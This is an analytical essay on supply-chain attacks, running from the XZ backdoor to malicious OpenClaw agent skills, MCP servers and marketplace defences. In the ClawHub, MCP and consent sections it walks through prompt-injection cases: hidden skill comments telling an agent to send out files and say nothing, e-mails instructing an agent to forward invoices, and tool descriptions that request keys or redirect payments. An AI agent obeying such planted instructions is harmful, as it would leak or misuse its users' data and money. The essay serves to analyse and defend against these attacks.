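Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who described himself as "*not* a security researcher", noticed that remote logins on Debian's development version were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ itself, as he reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

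Freund privately alerted Debian and other distributions on 28 March and published his findings the next day. The backdoor had been available for 33 days, so the three-day wait that now protects many npm users would not have stopped it. Debian's slow releases did help, because the backdoored versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems. The Intercept (2024) credits Freund with averting "a large-scale security catastrophe".

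Because the software was open, Freund could trace the slowdown from one program into another, compare the release archive with the public source, and give the evidence to other people, one of whom extracted the hidden code. A customer of a closed product would probably have reported the slowdown to its publisher. XZ's publisher was Jia Tan, and Freund deliberately did not report the bug to the project.

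No one appears to have found the backdoor by reviewing the code, which had been public for a month. Freund found it because it was slow, and he might have missed a more efficient version. Nobody knows how many similar backdoors have gone unnoticed, so one success is little evidence of how reliably openness exposes them.

Debian had vetted the people who package XZ but not the people who write it, so its safeguards didn't apply to Jia Tan, who never needed to become a Debian member. As with event-stream on npm, the attacker only had to earn the trust of one tired volunteer. Debian's power to modify programs also helped make the attack possible. OpenSSH does not use XZ's code directly, but Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages background services, and the modified version loaded XZ's code. Arch had not made this change, so its OpenSSH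 was not exposed.

The work needed to earn trust could not have deterred this attacker. If a programmer costs $150,000 a year, half her time for two and a half years costs $187,500. That is far too much for someone who wants to show people advertisements, but a government might consider it cheap for secret access to servers around the world. The person behind Jia Tan also valued that identity's good record only as a way in, so the threat of losing it was no deterrent.

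### What distributions changed

Debian went back to an older version of XZ on the day of Freund's private warning, and two days later it began rebuilding the machines that produce its packages. Arch started to build XZ from the public repository instead of the release archive. Building from the repository would have left the backdoor inactive, because the file that triggered it was only in the archive. An attacker could put such a file in the repository too, but more people might notice it there.

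For *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024), Vu, Dunlap and colleagues interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions, including Debian and Arch. All of them thought XZ was a turning point, and they doubted that volunteer communities could reliably defend themselves against this kind of manipulation. Most of their existing work was on reproducible builds, which let people independently build the same source code and check that they get identical files. This can expose tampering on a distribution's build machines, but it would not have exposed the backdoor in Jia Tan's release, because everyone who built from that archive under the same conditions would have got the same backdoored files.

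The maintainers were uniformly hostile to new identity checks, which they thought would be ineffective and would clash with their communities' norms. Debian already checks its own members, but extending this to every upstream author would be an enormous job. A verified name also doesn't guarantee good conduct. In a comment on LWN's article about the attack, *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, willy (2024) pointed out that gambling debts or appeals to patriotism can lead even a project's trusted founder to betray it.

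Only one of the five distributions, Wolfi, scanned its packages for malware. Three of the researchers worked for Chainguard, the company behind Wolfi and its scanner, Malcontent, but their own tests did not flatter it. They ran several tools on 30 known malicious packages and more than 1,700 projects they assumed to be harmless:

| Tool | Malicious packages caught | Harmless projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
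| VirusTotal | 22 of 30 | 3% |
| Malcontent | 16 of 30 | 50% |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 29 of 30 | 59% |

Even VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of nearly 90 security companies, would produce about 30 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless packages, and someone would have to investigate each one. Wolfi reduces this work by reviewing only warnings new since the previous version. When Vu and colleagues tried this approach with Malcontent, it caught four of ten planted pieces of malware and raised false alarms on eight of 30 harmless comparisons.

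## ClawHub, an open market for agent skills

The scanners that Vu and colleagues tested look for harmful code. An agent skill can do harm without containing any, because its main part is a text file of instructions for an AI agent. ClawHub is the public market for skills written for one such agent, OpenClaw. In early 2026, almost anyone could publish there.

### OpenClaw and its skills

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. An AI model decides how to carry out each request, and OpenClaw then runs commands, edits files and contacts websites. Many users also connect it to their e-mail, calendars and notes. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) warns that unless users put OpenClaw in a sandbox themselves, an attack through it can reach essentially the whole system.

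The software engineer Peter Steinberger released the agent as Clawdbot in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. He renamed it in late January at the request of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and soon renamed it again. *ClawdPwned*, a conference abstract, reports that more than 141,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, roughly how users bookmark software they like. Steinberger still described it as a hobby project. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot* quotes his warning that "most non-techies should not install this".

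A skill is a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for reviewing code. The top of the file lists the skill's name, a one-line description, the requested permissions and phrases such as "review code" that should trigger it. The file then gives the agent three steps in plain English: read the source files in a folder, run a script on each one and write a report. The agent at first loads only the name and description. When a request matches them, it reads and follows the rest of the file. Any script runs with the agent's permissions.

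Many skills have no scripts. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found at least one script in 44% of the skills on ClawHub and in 12% to 16% of those from three other sources.

In the simplest attack, a skill's instructions direct the user to harmful code hosted elsewhere. VirusTotal examined a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged. Its instructions told users to download and run a program before using the skill, and that program was a Trojan horse. Many useful skills depend on another program, so a request to install one first is not suspicious in itself.

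A skill can also direct the agent without the user noticing. Liu, Wang and colleagues made up an example in which a skill for writing documentation contains a comment that is hidden when the page is displayed normally. The comment tells the agent to send the user's project files to an outside server and not to mention it. They found similar hidden instructions in 31 skills. This is a form of prompt injection, the placing of text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It is easier to do in a skill than on a web page, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions.

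### One campaign, 335 skills

Few people published skills before mid-January 2026. By early February they were publishing several hundred a day, according to *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Snyk. The main hurdle for publishers was a requirement, listed in OpenClaw's documentation from that period, to have a GitHub account at least a week old. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, a newcomer's dues were a one-week wait, which anyone could complete in advance on as many accounts as they liked.

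Attackers uploaded the first wave of malicious skills between 27 and 29 January, according to a timeline in Secure Blink's *Open Claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills* (2026). A few days later the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious ClawedBot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of these to one campaign. The researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent in the audit and checked every finding himself.

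The campaign's skills came with professional-looking documentation and a section headed "Prerequisites". Windows users had to download a program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. Mac users had to copy a command from another website and paste it into the terminal. The command contained scrambled text that, once decoded, downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Over 100 of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, whose users were likely to have a wallet. Others offered to summarise YouTube videos, and 28 claimed to keep the user's software up to date.

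VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub account, hightower6eu. They delivered the same programs that Koi had found, so one account probably published most of the campaign. The share of publishers who meant harm must therefore have been much smaller than the 12% of skills that Koi counted as malicious.

The deterrence condition explains why reputation didn't restrain this publisher. The skills were free and the account was disposable, so the publisher would lose no honest income if caught, while a single wallet could hold thousands of dollars.

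The six skills outside the main campaign used other methods. Two of them did search the betting site Polymarket, but a line about 180 lines into the working code gave an outsider control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool but sent away the file where OpenClaw kept its passwords and keys.

### Reports and scanners

Steinberger responded on 2 or 3 February by letting users report skills, and the documentation says that ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three reports from different users. Each user could have 20 reports open at a time, so hiding 335 skills this way would have taken at least 1,340 reports from at least 67 users. An attacker who generates skills in bulk can easily publish them faster than users can report them. Moderators could act faster by banning the account, but user reports gave them little help with a skill whose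 victims hadn't noticed anything, and a password thief has every reason to avoid noticeable problems such as crashing the computer.

OpenClaw announced on 7 February (the date given in Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, 2026) that VirusTotal would scan every skill. ClawHub packs the skill into one file and computes a hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If VirusTotal has already analysed a file with the same hash, ClawHub uses that verdict. Otherwise it uploads the skill, and an AI model reads the instructions and scripts and describes what they do. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

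The AI model was needed because fingerprints have the same weakness as the Dirty Dozen's checksums. OpenClaw acknowledged that the scans were "not a silver bullet" and that a skill could use ordinary language to instruct an agent to do something malicious without triggering any virus signature.

ClawHub also introduced its own scanner, ClawScan. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, an audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, summary, requested powers and contents fit what users would reasonably expect. Access to passwords is acceptable if the skill needs it and discloses it. This resembles Mozilla's "No Surprises" rule for Firefox extensions, except that a language model makes the first judgment. In a verdict ClawHub (2026) published in March, the model gpt-5-mini classified a skill as benign with high confidence because its code matched its stated purpose.

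Sanctions on publishers also became broader. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that a severe finding can put a publisher's whole account on hold, so anything it publishes later may start out hidden. This would have been a much better response to the February campaign than counting complaints about each skill.

### What still got through

Between February and May, Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked and found five. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the findings on 25 June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

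| What the skill offered | What it did | How it got past the scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Two assistants for the trading site TradingView | Led Mac users to a program that stole their data | Kept the harmful command on another website |
| Links to services such as Reddit and Spotify | Installed Atomic Stealer | Added 22 megabytes of padding to the file |
| Advice on banks and brokers | Recommended products through links that earned the publisher commission | Contained no conventional malware |
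| A joint cryptocurrency launch | Had agents pool money in the operator's wallet, then bought the new coin before they could | Contained no conventional malware |

The TradingView skills used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the February campaign, but with a new server and a new program. ClawHub's audit still passed one and had no verdict on the other. The padded skill is more worrying because people could still download it in mid-May, although JFrog, another security company, had described it in March and researchers had publicly identified the server it connected to in February. Many scanners skip very large files, and this skill put the harmful command at the beginning, before the padding.

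The financial adviser skill was more abusive than malicious. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always use the links there, which credited the publisher with any sale. Zango's adware had shown its advertisements in separate windows, whereas the agent presented these as its own advice. The publisher could also change the recommended products at any time without updating the skill.

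Any skill that reads outside material can become harmful after it passes review, because that material can change. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration in June in which a security firm got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces and advertised it. After the skill had passed every check, the firm replaced the page it linked to. A daily scan of the skill's files wouldn't reveal the change, because the files stay the same. Chrome forbids extensions from loading outside code partly for this reason, but a similar ban would be hard to apply to agents, since reading web pages is much of what people use them for.

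OpenClaw deleted the five skills Unit 42 reported and banned the accounts behind them. On 1 June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA, which would document what each skill does and run its own analysis tool on every skill. By July, OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) described a tool that runs several companies' scanners and passes their results to a judge for a final decision.

Unit 42's count of five is much smaller than Koi's 341, and the scans probably removed the most obvious copies of the February campaign. But Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its count can't be converted to a rate. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against malicious skills, including Koi's product, so Koi and Unit 42 are no longer independent of each other.

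### Why the counts disagree

Published estimates of the share of skills that are harmful range from 0.16% to more than 40%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the lowest in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, where they required evidence that a skill had misbehaved. They collected 98,380 skills and searched them for 14 warning signs, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to a minute in an isolated container containing fake passwords and recorded any attempt to send the passwords out. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills flagged in these tests and confirmed 157 as malicious.

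| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Share | Does an author's employer sell security services? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, February 2026 | Malicious skills | 11.9% | Yes |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, nearly all on ClawHub, February 2026 | At least one critical warning | 13.4% | Yes, Snyk |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same skills | Malice, after a check by hand | 1.9% | Yes, Snyk |
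| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 on two other sites, December 2025 | Malice, carelessness or a risky pattern | 26.1% | Yes, one lead author's |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 on the same two sites, January 2026 | Malice, after a test run and a check by hand | 0.16% | No, universities |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 14,244 on ClawHub, by March 2026 | Warnings from OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | No, universities |
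| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 from elsewhere that two scanners had flagged | Still suspicious in the context of the whole project | 0.52% of those flagged | No, universities |

The two studies by Liu's teams covered the same websites a month apart and share a joint first author, yet one figure is about 160 times the other. Most of the gap must come from their different definitions. The 26.1% includes skills that don't specify which version of another package they need, which is careless but common. It also includes security tools, which have to do alarming things to test a system's defences.

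Liu, Wang and colleagues found what they call high-severity patterns, "strongly suggesting malicious intent", in 5.2% of skills. Even that share is about 30 times the later figure. Some of those patterns have innocent uses. For example, a skill that connects to a paid service may have to read the user's access key. The team tested its method on 200 skills that researchers had labelled by hand, and about 87% of the skills the method flagged had a vulnerability. This result supports the 26.1% figure as a measure of how common vulnerabilities are, but the test didn't measure how many publishers meant harm.

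The 0.16%, on the other hand, is too low. Liu, Chen and colleagues rechecked a tenth of the candidates that their test runs had not shown to be malicious. About 2% of these were attacks, which suggests roughly 80 more malicious skills and a total share of 0.24%. A further 93% contained a feature that would start only under conditions that didn't occur in the one-minute test. The researchers don't say how many of those features were harmful. If all of them were, the share would be about 4%. The researchers never ran the 94,000 skills with no warning signs, so some of those could be malicious too.

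More than half of the 157 confirmed skills came from one actor, who imitated well-known brands. As on ClawHub, the number of skills reflects how fast one attacker can copy more than how many attackers there are. The study also found 84% of the individual vulnerabilities in the text of SKILL.md files and under 9% in executable code, so a scanner that reads only code would have missed most of them.

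Snyk and Koi examined ClawHub within days of each other, but Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills and Koi confirmed 341. Snyk's detectors flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, close to Koi's 12%, so they probably picked up the same campaign. Snyk confirmed its 76 by hand and says the total is an undercount because it worked from a saved copy of the market. Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42, found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. Between 2% and 17% of ClawHub's skills were malicious in early February, and very few people were responsible for most of them.

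All three companies sell security products, so they gain from alarming numbers, and Koi and Snyk both used their reports to promote a scanner. But that incentive doesn't explain the gap between Koi's 12% and the universities' 0.16%, because Liu, Chen and colleagues studied other websites and collected their skills in January, when the ClawHub campaign was just beginning.

The highest figure in the table comes from ClawScan, OpenClaw's scanner, and university researchers doubted it. In mid-February, as the market passed 10,700 skills, Koi updated its count of malicious ones to 824, just under 8%. If that share still held in March and ClawScan caught every malicious skill, more than four-fifths of its warnings would have been about skills that Koi considered harmless. Users also learn to ignore warnings when two skills in five carry one.

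Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many such warnings still seemed justified in the context of the surrounding project. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks dangerous by itself, but less so if it belongs to an established project for managing cloud servers. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own AI-based one had flagged, and had a language model compare each with the documentation and some of the code in its GitHub repository. Only 15 of 2,887 skills remained suspicious.

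This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, though the 0.52% figure is less certain than it looks. An attacker can put a malicious skill in a convincing repository, and the model was given at most three code files from each repository. Two researchers also examined 18 of the repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, but that result is compatible with a true malicious rate as high as 15%, since a random sample of 18 would then contain no malicious repositories about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). The test also left out ClawHub, whose skills have no repository to compare them with, so nobody knows how many of ClawHub's own warnings would have been dismissed.

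The scanners' conflicting results support the same conclusion. Five of them checked the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh, another market, and 8,402 skills were flagged by at least one scanner. Of those, 72% were flagged by only one scanner, and 33 skills were flagged by all five.

### What downloads and stars were worth

ClawHub displayed each skill's download and star counts and used them to rank search results. In January 2026, before the malicious campaign, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed that the download count was easy to inflate. He published a skill with a harmless backdoor and used a simple program to request the download repeatedly. ClawHub counted every request, more than 4,000 of them, and the skill became the most downloaded on the site. Developers in seven countries then installed it, according to The Stack. OpenClaw later hired O'Reilly as its lead security adviser.

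By March ClawHub limited how often one person could add to a skill's download count. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* (2026) describes how researchers at the company, which sells security products, got around the limit. Anyone on the internet could directly call the function that added a download, so the researchers did this and skipped every check. Their skill, which claimed to manage Outlook e-mail and calendars, rose to first place in its category. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, and each time it sent the researchers the user's name and network domain. OpenClaw fixed the flaw within 24 hours of their report.

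The researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for e-mail and calendars. The agent chose theirs and explained that it had the highest score, which depended partly on downloads. A person might wonder why a skill with 20,000 downloads has no discussion anywhere. An agent that picks by score installs the skill because of its faked reputation, and it can do so for every user who makes the same request.

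The download counter had the same defect as TRUSTe's privacy seal, because a dishonest publisher could get any number of downloads in minutes, while an honest one had to wait for real users.

Evidence on whether genuinely popular skills are safer is mixed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh, which suggests that they are. But they didn't scan the less popular skills there, so critical problems may be rare across the whole market. In a comparison by Holzbauer and colleagues, at least one scanner flagged 19% of all skills on Skills.sh, 16% of those with more than 1,000 installations and 21% of those in repositories with more than 1,000 stars. These differences are small, and most of the flags were probably false alarms, so they reveal little about whether popular skills are more or less likely to be malicious.

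Rotifer, a project that promotes its own scanner, checked the 50 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub and found that 17 carried a "Suspicious" label. The most popular skill, with 311,000 downloads, had also carried the label and then disappeared from ClawHub's download service. The label is weak evidence of malice, but a user who trusted the download ranking would have seen these skills first.

Names were also easy to imitate. More than two dozen skills in the February campaign had names such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own tool. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on look-alikes of official publisher names. ClawHub now has a procedure for companies and projects to claim their names, but the rightful owner must notice the problem and provide proof.

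Fixing the counter would not have stopped attackers who got real downloads. In August, researchers at Zenity Labs described a group that copied existing skills on Skills.sh and left them harmless while people installed them. Once the copies had a respectable number of installations, the group added instructions to steal passwords and keys. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, one family of these skills reached 1.7 million installations, including repeat installations by the same user. Vercel, which owns Skills.sh, removed the skills Zenity had identified, but anyone who had already installed one had to delete it by hand.

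## Controls on ChatGPT plugins, MCP servers and agent skills

A platform's control over an agent extension after installation depends largely on how the extension connects to the agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the three main designs that AI companies have tried.

### Three ways to extend an agent

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in 2023 to let the chatbot use live information and outside services. A plugin's publisher supplied a manifest listing each operation and its inputs. A travel plugin, for example, might offer a flight search that took two cities and a date. ChatGPT filled in those inputs and sent the request to the publisher's server, so none of the publisher's code ran on the user's computer. OpenAI reviewed every plugin, by machine and by hand, before listing it.

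Few developers or users took up plugins, and OpenAI shut them down on 9 April 2024. Li and colleagues blame the programming skill needed to write a manifest and the limited range of plugin functions. They don't blame the review, so the failure of plugins is not evidence that strict checks drive publishers away.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to reduce the number of separate connections developers had to write between AI applications and services. Connecting ten applications to 50 services might take 500 connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each service has to support MCP only once, for a total of 60 implementations. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this protocol. Like a ChatGPT plugin, it lists its tools and their inputs, but it can run on the user's own computer, often with all the user's permissions.

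Agent skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, replace the list of operations with plain instructions. A skill's author can list the tools the skill may use, but the standard doesn't require agents to follow that list. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applies it, but Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents does not.

| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
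| Who may publish | Developers whose plugin OpenAI approved | Anyone who can write a server and put it online | Anyone who can write a text file |
| Checks before listing | Automated and human review | Vary by directory; users can install from the source with none | Vary by market; users can copy the files with none |
| Where it runs | Publisher's server | User's computer or a remote server | Wherever the agent runs |
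| What the user approves | The plugin, for one conversation | The server and, in some applications, each action | The skill, once, for all later sessions |
| Who can withdraw it | OpenAI, for everyone at once | A directory can drop the listing, but users must delete local copies | A market can drop the listing, but users must delete their copies |

Li and colleagues rate plugins as by far the safest of the three designs. They seem generous in crediting plugins with keeping instructions separate from data, because a plugin that fetched web pages still returned text that ChatGPT read alongside the user's request. They are too harsh in saying that the major community markets require no security review, because ClawHub has scanned every skill since February 2026.

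### A permissive registry and a strict directory

The MCP project launched a preview of an official registry in September 2025. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes it as a central place where publishers list their servers and that other marketplaces can draw from. The registry holds descriptions of the servers but not the programs. A publisher must prove control of the name it uses, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain, so a stranger can't list a server under a company's domain.

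The Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its listings. Its maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and under its policy users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". This division of labour is reasonable for a community project if somebody else does the scanning. In October 2026 the security company OX reported finding no marketplace vetting across 15,465 public servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). OX also found listings with expired domains, which a stranger could register and use to answer agents' requests.

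OpenAI set much stricter rules when it opened ChatGPT to outside developers again in December 2025. It now calls their products plugins, and these new plugins are bundles that can contain an MCP connection, skills or both. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires publishers to verify their identity as a person or business. A publisher with an MCP server must also prove control of its domain and supply a video demonstration, five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline to act. If the plugin needs a login, the publisher must give OpenAI's reviewers a test account.

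The checks continue after publication. OpenAI scans each remote server daily and keeps new tools unavailable until it has approved them. If a change to an existing tool raises a problem, ChatGPT keeps using the approved description. A publisher who changes a skill must upload the whole package again. OpenAI can also remove a plugin that breaks its rules, which forbid hidden behaviour and descriptions that steer the agent away from competing plugins.

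The daily scan examines the descriptions and settings of a server's tools, but not the code that runs them, which stays on the publisher's machine. A publisher could therefore start keeping copies of the data that passes through the server without changing any description. OpenAI's identity check wouldn't prevent this, but it would make the publisher easier to find and sue. Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, but OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes it as a review of quality, reliability and usefulness, not of security.

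### The postmark-mcp server

Postmark, which sends e-mail for businesses, had its own MCP server on GitHub but says it had not published one on npm. On 15 September 2025 an npm user called phanpak uploaded a copy there under the name postmark-mcp. The early versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, released two days later, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing e-mail to an outside address. Those e-mails could include invoices, internal memos and password-reset links.

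Koi, whose software flagged the change, says the tool won developers' trust over 15 clean versions and that such a tool can be legitimate for months. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates all 15 versions to a span of about two days. Few people can have come to rely on the server in that time. Developers' trust probably came mostly from Postmark's name, and perhaps partly from the record of the publisher, phanpak, who had 31 other packages on npm and, according to Koi, a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

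Koi's estimate of the damage is also doubtful. Koi guessed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and so estimated that 300 organisations were affected and between 3,000 and 15,000 e-mails were stolen a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total. One organisation can download a package many times, so the number of victims may have been far below 300.

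The publisher never answered Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. That prevented new installations, but existing ones kept copying e-mail until users removed them.

The official MCP registry's name check would have stopped phanpak from using Postmark's domain, but npm let anyone claim an unused name. A sandbox would not have stopped the blind copies, because they were sent through Postmark, which the server needed to access to send legitimate e-mail.

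### Misusing the powers the user granted

The publisher in the Postmark case was dishonest, but prompt injection can cause an agent to misuse its powers in the same way even when the publisher, the user and the agent's maker are all honest.

Suppose a woman lets an agent read her mail and send replies. She uses an MCP server that isn't malicious and runs it in a sandbox that can connect only to her mail provider. A stranger sends her a message with an instruction in small print to forward her latest invoices to another address. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent calls the tool for reading messages, and their text is added to her request in the model's context window, the text the model works from. The model may treat the stranger's instruction as part of its task and call the tool for sending messages to forward the invoices to that address.

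The sandbox allows this because the server has only read mail, sent mail and connected to the permitted provider, all of which it is supposed to do. If she had asked the agent to forward the same invoices to her accountant, the server would have performed the same operations. The two cases differ in who wanted the message sent, but the request to the mail server doesn't record that. A stricter sandbox would have the same problem as long as it allowed the server to read and send mail.

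Attackers could once exploit a similar weakness in databases by typing a command into a form that asked for a name. Programmers fixed this by sending the program's commands and the user's entry separately, so the database never treats a name as a command. Li and colleagues point out that skills have no such separation, because the model processes a skill's instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text. MCP separates them only partly. The agent must fill in defined fields when it calls a tool, but the tool's reply can still contain text that looks like an instruction.

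This makes the problem harder than it was with the grammar checker in Chrome, whose users had to worry about what its publisher did with their text. Here, anyone who can send the user an e-mail can attack, and code signing, reviews of the publisher and the publisher's fear of losing customers have no effect on that person.

The user can reduce the danger by giving the agent fewer permissions. An agent that can only draft replies can't send invoices. One that can write only to her existing contacts couldn't write to the stranger's address, but it couldn't answer a new customer either. She could also approve each message before it goes out, but with 40 messages a day, she may stop reading them carefully.

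A sandbox still limits how far the damage spreads. In this example, the stranger could not use the mail server to open her tax records or contact a website of his own. The sandbox's usefulness depends on how many attacks need powers the user has not granted.

### What AgentBound blocks

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) tested this with *AgentBound*, a permission system for MCP servers modelled partly on Android's. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user grants access to a particular folder or web address. AgentBound runs the server without modifying it in a container, a closed-off environment that blocks all other access.

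The researchers had a language model write manifests for 296 popular servers. Of these manifests, 83.1% listed outgoing network connections and 79.6% listed environment variables, which are settings that often hold passwords and keys. At least 62% of the servers must therefore need both, and a server with both could steal a key unless the user restricts which variables it can read and which addresses it can contact.

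The manifests were mostly accurate, though less often than the headline figures suggest. Bühler and colleagues asked the developers of 96 servers to check their manifests and report that 80.9% were accurate. But 74% of the requests got no reply, and some discussions were still open. The percentages imply only 21 verdicts, of which 17 were favourable. Even if the developers who answered were typical, a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to over 90%.

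In a separate check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The model's manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 individual permissions, or about 96%, but many of these were easy to get right because few servers need permissions such as camera access. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched in full. Of the 29 errors, 23 left out a permission that the researchers had included, so a typical error would stop part of a server from working rather than give it too much access.

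Bühler and colleagues then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks involving eight servers, failed to block those involving five, and blocked only some for the last server, which combined several attacks.

| What the server did | Did AgentBound block it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A maps server contacted a different address from the one it claimed to use | Yes | The user had allowed only the real address |
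| A server changed its tool's description to ask the agent for secret keys | Yes | The server had no access to the keys |
| A clock server told the agent to redirect payments made through another server | No | The other server had permission to make payments |
| A chat server let an attacker slip commands into its database | No | The server needed the database to work |

The clock server resembles the e-mail example because its text led the agent to misuse a tool that worked properly. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound can't prevent attacks that stay within the permissions.

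AgentBound probably also works somewhat less well in ordinary use than in the tests. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests, and one of them granted the permissions, whereas a hurried user may allow access to a whole disk instead of a folder. AgentBound also installs the server's package before it closes off the network, so a malicious install script might be able to act first.

AgentBound added a few hundred milliseconds when a server started and less than one millisecond to each later operation, which a user waiting for a language model would not notice. Such protection is harder to apply to skills. A skill that consists only of text has no program to put in a container, so the user has to confine the whole agent. A skill needn't state what access it requires, so the user has little basis for deciding how tightly to confine the agent.

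### Approval covers one moment

Li and colleagues describe the problem of consent with two sets: *A*, all the actions an agent can take, and *D*, the actions a skill declares. A user who installs a skill for converting images approves all of *A*, though she thinks she is approving only *D*, which consists of reading one image and writing another. The difference, *A* ∖ *D*, might include sending her files to a stranger, and the skill can take any of these actions in every later session without asking again.

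The approval also still applies after the skill changes, because it is tied to the skill's name and not to a particular version. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) likewise describes how updates inherit the trust that earlier versions earned. Tests and incidents in 2026, such as those reported by TechRadar and by Constantin (2026) in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, showed that a skill's behavior can change after people or scanners have approved it.

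An agent could tie each approval to a fingerprint of the skill's files and ask for approval again when the fingerprint changes, much as a lock file holds a package to one version. Users would then have to approve every small correction. The fingerprint also wouldn't detect changes to outside material the skill uses. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 skills, about 12%, relied on untrusted outside sources for instructions.

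Deleting a skill may not undo its effects either. Many agents read standing instructions from a file at the start of each session, and a skill with permission to write files can add instructions there that remain after the user deletes the skill.

Asking the user before every action solves some of these problems, but a malicious server can do harm before the agent has anything to ask about. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026) described servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. They launched a data-stealing program as soon as they started, before the agent had called any of their tools.

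### What marketplaces might owe their users

Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technologist who works on platform governance, argues that marketplaces should take responsibility for what they distribute. In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026) says that a marketplace should be able to establish from its own records which extension ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped. He proposes six duties to make this possible. If npm had accepted them in 2025, they would have helped unevenly against postmark-mcp:

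| Proposed duty | Likely effect on postmark-mcp |
|---|---|
| Verify publishers and track versions | Users could have seen that Postmark was not the publisher |
| Disclose access in plain language | Little, since the server did need to send e-mail |
| Restrict risky actions by default | Little, unless users had to approve every recipient |
| Give users a readable record of activity | Useful only if the record included blind copies |
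| Be able to disable an extension so that it stops running | Would have stopped the installed copies |
| Remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify users | Would have told victims to change exposed passwords |

The duties that would have helped most after the theft began are also the hardest to impose on skills. A marketplace can disable an installed extension only if the agent checks with it regularly, and a copy of a skill passed between colleagues has no link to any marketplace. Being able to disable extensions centrally also creates a new risk. In 2019, an expired Mozilla certificate disabled almost everyone's Firefox extensions.

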